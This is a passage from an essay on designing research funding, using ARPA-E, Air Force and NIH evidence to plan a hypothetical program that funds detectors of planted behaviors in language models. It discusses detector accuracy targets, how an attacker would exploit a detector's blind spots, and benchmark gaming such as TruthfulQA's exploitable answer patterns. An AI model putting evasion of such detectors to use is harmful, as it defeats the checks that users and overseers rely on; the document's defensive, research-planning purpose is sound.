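The 90 and 5 percent in the hypothetical target are round numbers, and a skeptic could fairly ask where they came from. ARPA-E could better justify the numbers in its BEEST program (Batteries for Electrical Energy Storage in Transportation) because they followed from the program's purpose. According to ARPA-E's *BEEST*, that purpose was to let electric cars meet or beat gasoline cars on price and performance. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) reports that the 2010 funding announcement required a complete battery system to store more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and 300 per liter, and to cost $250 or less per kilowatt-hour. Lithium-ion systems at the time typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour. ARPA-E allocated $35 million and funded ten teams.

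Danielson (2011), in *The BEEST*, a briefing by the program's director, shows how the numbers connect to what a driver wants. He started from two facts about the competition: a gasoline car cost about 24 cents a mile, and drivers would need a range of at least 250 miles to stop worrying about running out. His figures imply a car that travels four miles on a kilowatt-hour and carries a 300-kilogram battery. That gives

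energy needed = 250 miles ÷ 4 miles per kWh = 62.5 kWh

energy density needed = 62,500 Wh ÷ 300 kg ≈ 208 Wh/kg,

which is where the 200 comes from. The price matters for the same reason. At $250 per kilowatt-hour that battery costs about $15,600, and at the prices in the announcement it would have cost $50,000 to $75,000.

The derivation is public, so anyone can check it, and it has a gap. In Danielson's table, a car with a 250-mile range and a battery at $250 per kilowatt-hour costs 27 cents a mile, 3 cents more than a gasoline car. Matching gasoline at that range would have required a battery price between $150 and $200 per kilowatt-hour. With a 200-mile range, the car costs 25 cents a mile, which is close. A critic could use these figures to argue for a tougher target or a shorter range, but couldn't do so if the target came without a derivation.

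The target applied to the whole battery system, so nobody could meet it by quoting figures for a bare cell. Those figures are always better than the finished product's, because the product also needs a casing, wiring and usually cooling. For power, one of the secondary measures, Danielson gave 800 watts per kilogram for a cell but 400 for a system.

The target also left the chemistry open. ARPA-E's teams tried lithium-sulfur, magnesium-ion, zinc-air and solid-state lithium, and one team worked on supercapacitors, which store energy without a chemical reaction. Including four small exploratory projects, total funding had reached $52.8 million by September 2011.

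Battery prices later fell well below BEEST's target. *EVs4ALL Program Update* (Cheeseman, 2025) gives the state of the art as $120 per kilowatt-hour for a newer ARPA-E program that aims to get below $75. BEEST didn't necessarily cause the fall, since manufacturers were also building much larger factories. Still, a target can be far out of reach when a program starts and unremarkable a decade later, and AI safety targets will probably become outdated faster.

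The hypothetical program can do the same exercise by asking who will use the detector and on how many models. If b is the share of models that really contain a planted behavior, the chance that a flagged model is guilty is

0.9b / (0.9b + 0.05(1 − b)).

The manager has to decide who will use a detector before setting its target false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of doctored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones, and that one model in a hundred has been doctored. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag nine of the ten doctored ones and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Someone would have to investigate 59 models to find nine, so a flagged model has about a 15 percent chance of being doctored. A lab that releases a dozen models a year would hardly notice the false alarms, because it would see less than one a year. A website that hosts a million models from strangers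 would get around 50,000 and would switch the tool off. A 5 percent rate is therefore reasonable for the lab, but the website needs something closer to one in ten thousand.

The 90 percent figure has a different weakness, which is that it is an average over the behaviors in the test. An attacker with access to the detector will look for the 10 percent it misses and use only those. The average is fine for a buyer worried about careless suppliers, but the result on the hardest kind of behavior matters more to a buyer worried about a hostile government, so the target should include that figure separately.

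### Meeting the number and missing the purpose

A target fails when the easiest way to reach the number does nothing for the purpose. BEEST's secondary measures were meant partly to prevent this. A battery had to last 1,000 charging cycles and ten years, work from −30 to 65 degrees Celsius, and survive abusive charging and physical damage. Without the cycle requirement, a team could have met the energy target with a battery that wore out after a few months of daily charging. In 2011, for example, Envia Systems, which was aiming for 400 watt-hours per kilogram, had test cells that had lasted a little over 100 cycles.

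TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, is a well-documented example from AI safety. It contains 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a popular myth or misconception, and it was meant to measure whether a model would repeat the falsehood. Developers adopted it as a measure of honesty or factual accuracy, and OpenAI cited GPT-4's performance on it in 2023. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja examined the multiple-choice version, in which the model picks the true answer from a list. They showed that a simple decision tree could get 79.6 percent right without seeing the questions, because the true and false answers followed different patterns that a few crude rules could detect.

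Turner and Kurzeja did not show that any lab's model had used these patterns, and some of the high scores may have come from truthful models. But the score could no longer distinguish a truthful model from one that had picked up the test writers' habits. Program managers should fear this failure because training reinforces whatever raises the score, so it can happen without anyone cheating.

The problem is even harder to notice when scores on a safety benchmark rise with a model's general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared the two across many models and found this pattern on many of the benchmarks. A team could meet a target on such a benchmark by doing nothing and waiting for a more capable model to come out.

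Both problems could affect the hypothetical program. Suppose its staff take 100 models, plant a behavior in half of them by extra training, and leave the other half alone. A detector could then get a perfect score by learning to recognize extra training, but it would be useless because almost every model in real use has had extra training of some sort. The staff can fix this by giving the clean models the same amount of harmless extra training. They should also vary how the behaviors are planted, so that a detector can't succeed by recognizing one group's methods. To deal with the problem that Ren and colleagues describe, they can run an off-the-shelf model as an auditor on the same test each time and judge the teams only by how far they beat it.

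Before the call for proposals goes out, it would be worth paying somebody to spend a couple of weeks trying to hit the target without producing anything useful. This would cost far less than discovering such a loophole in year three.

### Set topics and open calls: the Air Force comparison

After choosing a target, a funder must decide how much the call for proposals should specify. It can set a topic, naming the technology or question it wants, or issue an open call and let applicants propose one. The best evidence on this choice comes from the US Air Force, which ran both kinds of call at the same time.

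The Air Force gives research contracts to small companies through the federal Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program. The program's Air Force topics were traditionally very narrow. One called for companies to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." From May 2018 the Air Force also ran an open competition, in which companies could propose anything they thought it might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches, using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards.

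The comparison is unusually reliable because both competitions used the same procedure. Evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force added up the scores and funded proposals from the highest score down until the budget ran out. No single evaluator could decide which side of the cutoff a firm fell on, and 81 percent of applicants had at least one sub-score that would have been normal on the other side. The ranking also fully determined who won, so the competitions suit a regression discontinuity design.

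Howell and colleagues estimated the effects of open and set-topic awards together. Leaving out the terms that adjust for rank, score and topic, their model is

later result = a + b₁ × (won) + b₂ × (won an open competition).

The effect of winning on a set topic is b₁, and the effect of winning an open competition is b₁ + b₂. For later military contracts outside the small-business program, b₁ was −8.6 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and b₂ was 20.0 points, so the effect of winning an open competition was 11.4 points. The outcome data run to January 2023, at least 37 months after the last award.

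| Later result | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning on a set topic |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the small-business program | +11.4 points | None detectable |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | None detectable |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | No gain, possibly a loss |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | +7 points | None detectable |
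| More small-business awards | None detectable | Higher, though the evidence is weak |

These are large effects for a small amount of money. An open award paid about $50,000 for three months' work that produced a report, while a set-topic award paid $150,000 for nine months. Firms that won set-topic awards mostly seem to have become better at winning more small-business awards, the opposite of what the Air Force wanted.

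The wording of a call seems to matter even when the applicants are similar. Open calls attracted firms that were somewhat smaller, more often based near venture capital, and much more likely to have raised some already, and these differences could have explained the whole result. But when Howell and colleagues adjusted for each firm's age, size and type of technology, the estimates hardly changed. Among the 507 firms that had applied to a set topic and later to the open competition, winning an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the set topics, winners on looser topics went on to produce more and better patents than winners on tight topics. The study measured looseness by how widely the proposals for a topic differed from one another.

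The estimates still have wide margins of error, and Howell and colleagues calculate that hidden differences between firms could, at worst, account for about half of the advantage in contracts and venture capital. The study also counts a later contract as a success even if it was for a different technology from the one the firm had proposed. Rathje works for the Air Force, and Howell held an unpaid government appointment in order to do the research. Neither fact makes the estimates wrong, and the study's design guards against wishful thinking much better than most in this field. Congress found the evidence persuasive enough to require every part of the Defense Department with such a program to run open competitions.

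Howell and colleagues think open calls worked because firms brought technologies that the military didn't know it could use. A startup with a product for civilian customers could spend three months finding an Air Force unit that might want it, then show investors that a very large buyer was interested. The gains were, if anything, larger among firms outside the aerospace and defense industry, which fits this account.

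### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

A study of university energy research seems to point the other way. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the publications of scientists who won grants from the Department of Energy or NSF with those of similar scientists who did not. After funding, the winners' work moved closer to the subject of the grant. The shift was largest for ARPA-E, which tries to attract people new to energy, and smaller for NSF's general calls.

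This is weaker evidence than the Air Force study. Popp and colleagues could match scientists only on what they observed, and a chemist already drifting toward batteries might be more likely to apply to ARPA-E. They also measured the papers' subjects, not their quality. Still, this is the result an agency would hope for if its problem was a shortage of people.

Moving scientists to new topics is expensive, though. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied calls from the National Institutes of Health for research on narrow topics such as pediatric brain tumors. Myers (2019), an earlier summary titled *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, explains the method. He used the money each call offered, how similar each scientist's past work was to the topic, and who applied to infer how much money makes up for a given change of direction. He estimates that a 30 percent change, which is common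 in his data, takes roughly $4 million, but each call set aside only $2 million to $3 million.

Similarity to past work mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the paper, reports that the effect of being in the top 1 percent for similarity was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. A call therefore mostly attracts researchers whose past work is already close to its topic, and doubling the budget brings in a few more whose work is slightly further away.

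The change also does not last. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the institutes' budgets. Winners published more than losers and moved toward the topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, found a similar pattern among 10,475 British grant holders. Researchers whose grants came with a theme shifted more than those who had proposed their own aims, but both groups tended to drift back when the funding ended. A Research on Research Institute study of Swiss and Norwegian grants also found no lasting shift, according to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape*.

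Researchers disagree over whether the newcomers do good work. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that pushing researchers away from what they know could make their publications less influential. But Myers concludes that targeted calls may more than make up for their extra cost, because the scientists who apply for them are more productive. Both could be true if the people who switch are unusually able but less effective than they would have been in their original fields.

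### Why the results differ, and which safety problems resemble which

Applicants prefer to propose whatever they are already doing, which reconciles the Air Force and ARPA-E findings. This preference helped the Air Force, because thousands of companies had technology that might be useful to the military and the Air Force didn't know about most of it. An open call was a cheap way to find out, and $50,000 was enough because nobody had to move into a new field. In clean energy, the problem was that too few people were working on the subject. An open call there gets more of what people were already doing, which is roughly what Popp and colleagues found with NSF's general calls.

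The award sizes are consistent with this. BEEST allocated an average of $3.5 million per team, close to Myers's estimate of the cost of a 30 percent change of direction, although he studied medical scientists. An Air Force open award is about one-eightieth of that estimate, which is enough for a company to describe its product to a new customer but not to fundamentally change its business.

The meaning of a set topic also varies across the studies. The Air Force's topics came close to naming a device, whereas BEEST named a result and let applicants choose the chemistry. Howell and colleagues point out that the Energy Department's small-business awards, which use broad topics such as solar hardware, have had strong positive effects. The Air Force evidence is therefore a much stronger argument against dictating the solution than against choosing the problem.

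Some AI safety problems resemble the Air Force's. Companies that run AI agents need ways to limit what an agent can touch, record what it did, and notice when it behaves oddly. Banks and computer security firms have worked on similar problems with human employees and ordinary software for decades. Someone at a fraud-detection company may have a tool that could be adapted to AI agents in a few months, and a safety funder is unlikely to know the company exists. For problems like this, a standing open call with small, quick awards makes sense. The evidence carries over imperfectly, because the Defense Department is an enormous buyer and the prospect of later contracts was a large part of what attracted applicants. A charity that cannot promise a customer would probably see smaller effects.

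Predicting from tests how a model will behave in real use is closer to clean energy, as is finding planted behaviors in large models without the training data. There are few existing products to adapt, and most of the people who could do the work are busy with something else. An open call on "AI safety" would attract plenty of proposals, but many would be existing projects reworded to fit the call. A funder with such a problem should name the result it wants and pay enough for people to switch to working on it.

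AI Forge's fifteen challenges and the UK AI Security Institute's list of questions are both broad set topics. This approach seems about right for a field short of people. A small open call alongside each, like the Air Force's, could bring in ideas the drafters missed.

For the hypothetical program, the call should specify the 90 and 5 percent target and leave the methods open. Given Myers's results, the manager should then think carefully about which researchers already work on similar problems. Malware analysts look for hidden behavior in software they didn't write. Some hardware engineers look for sabotaged circuits in chips from foreign factories. Some statisticians specialize in finding rare anomalies without too many false alarms. Detecting planted behaviors is a modest change of subject for these people, provided the call describes the problem in words they recognize and doesn't require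 publications on language models.

Myers also notes that hardly any funder pays scientists simply to change direction. Grants almost always pay for research, so newcomers have to learn a subject in their own time before they can write a competitive proposal. The hypothetical program could pay some of them to spend a few months learning how language models work before they have to promise anything. The newcomers may well go back to chips or malware after the three years. This matters less for a program that wants a working detector than for one trying to build a permanent field, but somebody will still have to keep the detector up to date, and the manager should know who will do it before the newcomers leave.

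## Choosing who selects the projects

The manager of the hypothetical program could fund the proposals that a panel of experts scores highest, or could read the proposals and decide. ARPA agencies leave the choice largely to the manager, with some checks. ARPA-E is the best place to study how this works, because researchers can compare the projects its directors picked with those they would have funded by following outside experts' scores.

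### From concept paper to award at ARPA-E

By law, ARPA-E's program directors set research themes, create programs, recommend and supervise projects, and can recommend ending a project that is failing. They serve three-year terms, which the agency can renew. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) states that only the head of the agency may make funding decisions, but staff told Goldstein and Kearney that the head follows the program director's recommendation in the vast majority of cases.

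Serving a short term should make program directors bolder, since someone who will leave in three years gains little from a record of safe choices. It also seems to help with recruiting. Program directors told the National Academies committee that even a large company or venture fund would have let them back only two or three projects at a time, while ARPA-E let them back about twenty.

As a first check, a new program director at ARPA-E has to defend the program idea in front of all the other program directors, in a debate the agency calls "constructive confrontation," a phrase it took from Intel. Several former directors said the worst outcome for a first pitch is that nobody challenges it. If the head of the agency then approves the program, ARPA-E publishes a call for proposals.

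Applicants start with a concept paper, which was five to seven pages long when the committee described the process and four pages in a 2024 call. Outside experts score it, half on its possible impact and half on its scientific and technical merit. The program director reads the scores and comments and draws up a list of applicants to encourage. A Merit Review Board settles the list by consensus, though the program director usually chairs the board. The head of the agency gives final approval.

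The people encouraged at this stage write a full application. Outside experts score it again, typically giving 30 percent of the weight each to impact, merit and the team's qualifications, and 10 percent to the management plan. Applicants can read the reviews and reply to them, which DARPA does not allow. ARPA-E's *IGNIITE 2024 Full Application FOA* limited replies to two pages of text and one of images. The board considers the scores and replies and makes recommendations, and the head of the agency decides. The agency then spends about 90 days negotiating a budget and milestones with each winner. It has no duty to spend the money, and the 2024 call reserved the right to make no awards.

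The whole process can be scheduled to take about six months. For a 2023 program on fast power semiconductors, ARPA-E's *Unlocking Lasting Transformative Resiliency Advances by Faster Actuation of Power Semiconductor Technologies* (2023) scheduled the call for late February, concept papers for March, full applications for June, replies to reviewers for July and selections for August, with about $48 million in funding.

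ARPA-E rejects most ideas at the first stage, where much of the selection depends on one person's quick reading. Of 10,227 concept papers submitted by the end of 2015, the agency encouraged 19 percent. It then selected 24 percent of the full applications, for an overall selection rate of about 5 percent. That rate was about 11 percent in focused programs and 2 percent in open calls. SCRA's *ARPA E OPEN 2021 Overview and Opportunities* warned applicants that each program director would read 400 to 800 concept papers in four weeks. A director who did nothing else for eight hours each working day would have 12 to 24 minutes per paper.

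The three-year term also has a drawback. Program directors spend their first 12 to 18 months looking after inherited projects, designing a program and soliciting proposals. That leaves 18 to 24 months to manage projects that usually run for two or three years, so 70 percent of projects change director at least once. The committee found no sign that these changes hurt projects, after adjusting for the type of organization and the size and length of the award. Support contractors who stay on help with the handover. The hypothetical program lasts three years after its awards begin, so a manager on a single three-year term will leave before it ends. The funder should name the successor early and let them sit in on the selection.

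### When directors overrule the reviewers

Goldstein and Kearney collected every full proposal that ARPA-E's focused programs received from 2009 to 2015 and that had scores in the standard format. This gave them 1,216 proposals from 33 programs. Most proposals had two to four reviewers, who each gave a score from 1 to 5. The directors selected 31 percent of the proposals.

Goldstein and Kearney measured how often directors departed from the reviewers by comparing their choices with those of a conventional funder, who would pick the proposals with the highest average scores. For a director who picked nine proposals, they counted how many were outside the nine with the highest averages. In their sample of finished projects, 55 percent were outside the top group. The figure was 52 percent when they ranked proposals by lowest score and 47 percent by highest score. If directors had ignored the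 scores completely, about 69 percent would have been outside the top group, because the agency turned down that share of proposals. By this measure, ARPA-E's directors were closer to ignoring the scores than to following them.

Directors differed in how often they picked low-scoring proposals. The National Academies committee, using a slightly different cutoff, found that the share of such picks ranged from about 30 percent in one program to 91 percent in another. Some directors told interviewers they wanted a mix of safe and risky projects, and others said they wanted only risky ones. Several also wanted varied approaches to the same target, and an outside reviewer who sees only a handful of proposals can't judge that variety.

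Between two proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to pick the one that reviewers disagreed about. Goldstein and Kearney found that a higher top score raised a proposal's chances considerably, but the lowest score made no detectable difference once they had accounted for the top score. So directors were willing to fund a proposal that one reviewer hated as long as another loved it. Goldstein and Kearney call the reviewer who loves it a "champion."

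Directors also read the comments, and some said they ignored the scores and read only the comments. Goldstein and Kearney checked fifteen words that reviewers might use, such as "novel," "risky" and "unproven." Only "creative" predicted selection after they adjusted for the average score, and it did so strongly. This finding is much less reliable than the one about champions, because reviewers used the word in only 2 percent of reviews, and testing fifteen words gives perhaps a one-in-seven chance of finding one that looks this good by luck.

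Goldstein and Kearney then tested whether the low-scoring picks did worse. They followed 165 projects that had ended before 2016, on which ARPA-E had spent $393 million, and recorded whether each had led to a publication, a patent application, or some contact with the market, such as private investment or a new company. They compared projects within the same program, adjusting for award size and organization type. Thirteen of the fifteen comparisons showed no significant difference. The two exceptions both involved proposals with a low minimum score, which were about 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of these outcomes.

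Those exceptions could easily be luck, since about one or two comparisons in fifteen would pass by chance under the loose standard of significance that the second one meets. But finding no clear difference doesn't show that there is none, because a sample of 165 projects could hide a large effect in either direction. For patent applications, proposals with a low average score did 3 points better, with a margin of error from roughly 20 points worse to 25 points better.

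The bigger gap is that Goldstein and Kearney, as they acknowledge, had no data on what happened to the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down. A director who funds a low-scoring proposal over a higher-scoring one gives up whatever the rejected proposal would have produced. Equal results among the funded projects are as consistent with scores having no bearing on results as with directors spotting merit the reviewers had missed. If scores have no bearing, directors choosing at random would have done about as well. The data also start with full proposals, most of which the same directors had already encouraged at the concept stage, so the study leaves out the stage where their discretion mattered most.

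The study period was also short. The oldest projects in the sample had started only six years before it ended, and ARPA-E aims for rare, large successes that may take decades to appear. The two researchers also had ties to their subject. The work began as consulting for the National Academies' review, and Kearney is an investor at a firm that backs some companies with ARPA-E funding. Their description of how directors choose projects still seems solid to me because it rests on the agency's own records.

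### Four proposals and two grants

Suppose the hypothetical program can fund two more teams and has four proposals to choose from. Three reviewers have scored each proposal from 1 to 5.

| Proposal | Scores | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| B | 5, 4, 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 5 |
| C | 4, 3, 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 4 |
| D | 5, 2, 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 5 |

From the same reviewer scores, a funder who ranks projects by their lowest or average score picks A and C, while one who ranks by highest score picks B and D.

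ARPA-E's directors would probably have done something in between. When Goldstein and Kearney included the middle score in their model, each extra point on the middle score raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 16 percentage points, and each extra point on the highest score raised it by about 6. B and D have the same highest score, but B's middle score is 4 and D's is 2, which gives B an advantage of about 33 percentage points. A and C have the same middle score as B but no champion, so they come slightly behind it. A typical director would fund B and either A or C, but not D, because two of its three reviewers disliked it.

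A manager should still find out why B got a 1. Suppose B's team wants to find planted behaviors by reading a model's weights. If the reviewer who gave the 1 wrote that nobody has made this work on a large model, that is close to a reason to fund B. If the reviewer wrote that the method needs the original training data, which the program's users won't have, B should lose. The score is the same in both cases, so it makes sense to ask reviewers for comments and let the applicant answer them.

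### Fellowships, where the panel did better

The best evidence against staff discretion comes from the National Institutes of Health. Outside scientists score each application, and NIH staff then decide what to fund, usually in order of score. Federal regulations make the reviewers' recommendations "advisory only and not binding," as the Good Science Project, a research-policy group, points out. Donna Ginther of the University of Kansas and Misty Heggeness of the US Census Bureau used this arrangement to compare the two kinds of judgment in a prestigious program for postdoctoral researchers. They found that peer review predicted high-quality science and later research independence better than program staff's discretion did, according to the University of Kansas' *Peer review process best method to determine scientific funding, study finds* (2020).

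This looks like a flat contradiction of ARPA-E's experience, but the two studies asked different things about different people.

Fellowship reviewers choose people, and a good record is a reasonable guide to an applicant's future career. At ARPA-E, which funds projects, Goldstein and Kearney found that reviewers' scores for merit and impact predicted which proposals the directors selected, while scores for qualifications and management had little or no relationship to selection. The directors gave little weight to reviewers' assessments of the applicants, which is the kind of judgment fellowship panels are probably best at.

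NIH and ARPA-E also differ in their staff. An NIH program officer is typically a career official who oversees many grants and has little control over a fellow's work once the money is awarded. An ARPA-E director has spent months studying one problem, wrote the call for proposals, and will manage the winning projects. A director who backs a flawed proposal because of one good idea in it may therefore be able to fix the flaws later, which an NIH officer usually cannot do.

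The comparison also depends on how success is measured. Research independence at NIH usually means winning a research grant of one's own, which another panel of scientists awards. When peer review predicts independence, it is therefore partly predicting the opinions of future peer reviewers. This favors the panels a little, but the result is still meaningful because the panels also predicted better science. ARPA-E's measures, such as patents and investment, come from outside the review system, though they were taken very early.

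Other research indicates that peer review does predict results, though modestly. The National Academies committee cites a study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha of nearly thirty years of NIH grants, in which funded projects with scores one standard deviation worse had 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents. Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the same grants and found that scores predicted results only near the very top. In a randomized trial by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals. A panel can therefore be informative on average and still misjudge the proposals that an ARPA most wants. Managers make mistakes too. In a study of hiring that the committee also cites, people whom managers hired despite low test scores left their jobs sooner than people who had scored higher.

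The hypothetical program could use both methods. If it pays malware analysts or chip engineers to spend a few months learning about language models before they propose anything, a panel should rank the applicants, because the program is choosing people rather than projects. When it chooses which detection methods to fund, the manager should make the final recommendation, because the manager will supervise those projects.

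### Who chooses in AI safety

Most philanthropic money for AI safety goes through staff grantmakers, who have about as much discretion as program directors at ARIA or ARPA-E and often fewer checks on their decisions.

Some of these grantmakers do more than respond to applications. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* calls this "active grantmaking." A grantmaker might write a plan for a new organization and look for someone to found it, design a funding program, or persuade an existing grantee to take on another line of work. This is most of a program manager's job, but without the fixed term or the single measurable target.

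AI safety has had too few people to select projects. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, has acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers held back its spending in the area, and that the shortage was partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He added that when his team looked for good projects it had missed, it found surprisingly few that were ready to fund. An open call is poorly suited to this lack of ready projects, which a manager who builds teams handles better.

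Regranting is one way around the shortage. A funder gives an individual, usually someone with technical knowledge and a wide network, a budget to award largely as they see fit. The FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, did this in 2022, and the funding platform Manifund has done it for AI safety since 2023. Regrantors can move fast and may hear about a promising student long before a foundation does. But they usually don't design a program or manage the work afterward, so regranting copies only the ARPA model's individual discretion over awards, which Azoulay and colleagues suspect works poorly by itself.

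Regranting also makes it much easier for any given project to find a champion. Suppose ten people each have a budget, and each has a 5 percent chance of seeing the merit in an odd but good proposal. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them funds it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

A single grantmaker with the same judgment would have funded the proposal 5 percent of the time. But the same calculation applies to a harmful proposal that each grantmaker has a 5 percent chance of mistaking for a good one, such as a plan to publish a method for planting behaviors in a model that no tool can find. People who know one another and read the same things don't judge independently, so the true chance that at least one of them says yes would be lower in both cases. Still, a rule that lets one enthusiast decide suits projects whose worst outcome is wasted money, not projects that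 could do damage.

### The complaint about informal judgment

Critics, including some rejected applicants, complain that AI safety funders judge proposals too informally. They say funders reject projects for not meeting a high standard without explaining what the standard is or how they applied it. The critics argue that without written criteria, grantmakers will gradually favor whatever feels familiar, and applicants can't plan their work to meet a standard they haven't seen. They point to funders of homeless shelters, who publish scoring sheets that award a set number of points for each result.

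Grantmakers have given several reasons for relying on judgment rather than numerical measures. One is that nobody can estimate the effect of a safety grant well enough for the number to be useful. Another is that applicants would learn to hit any published measure, for example by holding dozens of pointless meetings with officials if the funder counted meetings. The ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI, adds in *Our grantmaking process* that it is willing to back projects that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough, and compares itself to a hedge fund or a venture capital firm.

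Unlike venture capital investors, who eventually learn which companies made money and can use that to assess their judgment, AI safety funders may never learn which grants mattered. Their grantmakers can therefore spend years at the job without getting much better at it. This is a reason to write down more predictions when making grants. Funders can't count the catastrophes they helped avoid, but they can record that they expect a team to build a working detector within a year and two other groups to use it, and then check whether this happened.

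The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The critics want grantmakers to score each proposal against written criteria and explain any decision that goes against the scores, but they don't want the scores to be binding. ARPA-E already works roughly this way, and its directors have gone against the scores about half the time. The grantmakers are right that a mechanical ranking would be bad, but that isn't a reason to avoid publishing criteria or explaining decisions.

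Some funders have the drawbacks of both systems. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that mostly supports individuals and small projects, has described having one fund manager investigate each application and score it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold (2.5 at one point). A proposal that one manager rated +5 and two others rated 0 would average 1.7 and fail, while one that all three rated +3 would pass. Like a peer review panel, the fund could reject a project that one manager strongly supported because others were indifferent, but it lacked the written criteria that a panel would have had.

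The easiest improvement is to publish priorities. An individual grantmaker did this in *my grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, which limits technical grants to work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. Researchers can use this criterion to decide whether to seek a grant, and critics can dispute it.

### Conflicts of interest in a small field

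If an ARPA-E program director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, another director runs the review and manages the project if it is funded. This works because the agency has other directors with overlapping expertise, and because energy research is a large field.

AI safety is a small field. Anyone who knows enough to judge a proposal on planted behaviors has probably worked or shared an office with some of the applicants, and may well have dated or lived with one. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, replying in 2019 to *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, described a "relatively informal procedure" and expected a more formal policy by the next round. The fund may have tightened its rules since. Another commenter in the same discussion noted that most of the independent researchers the fund had recently supported had little or no online presence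 that the commenter knew of, which would have made it hard for outsiders to check those choices.

A grantmaker who has worked with someone knows whether they finish things, which a proposal won't show. A ban on funding anyone the grantmaker knows would discard that knowledge, and in this field it might leave nobody to judge proposals. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals near their own area, so shared expertise doesn't necessarily lead to favoritism and may make evaluators too harsh. But a grantmaker with a financial, employment, family or romantic tie to an applicant should take no part in the decision. For old colleagues and co-authors, it may be enough to declare the tie in writing and have someone else make the recommendation.

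A manager's next job can create a conflict of interest that is easier to miss. Of the sixteen program directors who had left ARPA-E when the National Academies committee counted, five had gone into industry and five into universities. Managers who serve short terms in AI safety will often move to a lab or research group that applied to them for funding. The term limit that makes them bold therefore also gives them a reason to please future employers. A funder can ask managers to report any job discussions with an applicant and to hand that applicant's project to someone else until the discussions end.

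Small funders seldom have a second expert who can take over a decision when the first has a conflict of interest. They could borrow one from each other, since ARIA, the UK AI Security Institute and the larger charities all employ people who could judge such a proposal. A borrowed expert is also less likely to worry about offending a colleague.

### Keeping discretion accountable

The hypothetical program's manager should publish the criteria and their weights with the call for proposals, and state that the scores will not decide the outcome. Reviewers should score proposals alone and explain their scores before seeing anyone else's, because a proposal's strongest supporter tends to lower their score during discussion. Applicants should have a few days to reply to the reviews in up to two pages.

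The manager then recommends projects and writes a paragraph on each proposal chosen from below the scoring line and each one rejected from above it. At ARPA-E's rate, this would mean explaining about half the awards and a similar number of rejections, which would take an afternoon or two. In each paragraph, the manager should explain what they saw that the reviewers didn't, giving a reason such as "Reviewer 2 thinks this can't work on large models, but the team's preliminary result suggests otherwise" rather than a comment like "Exciting team."

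A second person has to approve the program manager's choices. At ARPA-E this is the head of the agency, and a charity could use a board member or a grantmaker from another funder. The approver should be able to refuse a project because of an undeclared conflict of interest, a missing reason or a danger to the public, but not merely because they would have chosen differently. Without that limit, the program would soon return to funding only what two people can agree on. One well-argued objection should be enough to stop any publication that could cause harm, such as the release of deliberately altered models or the methods used to make them, even if the manager strongly supports it.

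Written reasons also protect against pressure from outside science. A manager who can overrule reviewers to back a strange idea can also overrule them to please a minister or a donor. Defenders of peer review have long valued it partly because it resists political influence, and Ginexi warns in *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* that the principle of scientists deciding what gets funded is now under threat at NIH. A manager's discretion is only as trustworthy as the manager, but a record of scores and reasons at least lets other people notice when the reasons stop making sense.

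Finally, the program should keep track of the proposals it turned down, information that Goldstein and Kearney lacked. A year or two later, someone can email the high-scoring applicants who lost and ask whether they did the work anyway and how it went. When the manager can't choose between two proposals, they could toss a coin and record that they did, which would make the later comparison fairer. One program with a handful of awards would learn almost nothing from this, but if several safety funders kept the same records and pooled them, within five years or so they could say whether their grantmakers' judgment is better than the reviewers' scores.

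## Spreading money across different approaches

A manager can pick ten good proposals one by one and still end up with a bad set, because all ten may depend on the same mistaken belief. Backing proposals that have a champion among the reviewers doesn't prevent this, since the champions may all like the same idea. The manager therefore has to judge the program's projects together, as a portfolio, and decide how many teams should attempt the same thing and how different their attempts should be. Economists have mostly studied the number of teams, but in AI safety the differences between their attempts probably matter more.

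### Paying for the same result more than once

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, argued that paying several teams to solve the same problem could cost less than paying one, even though the funder needs only one solution. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought this approach suited the Air Force best when the advance was large, when nobody knew which design would turn out best, and when a prototype cost little compared with the finished system.

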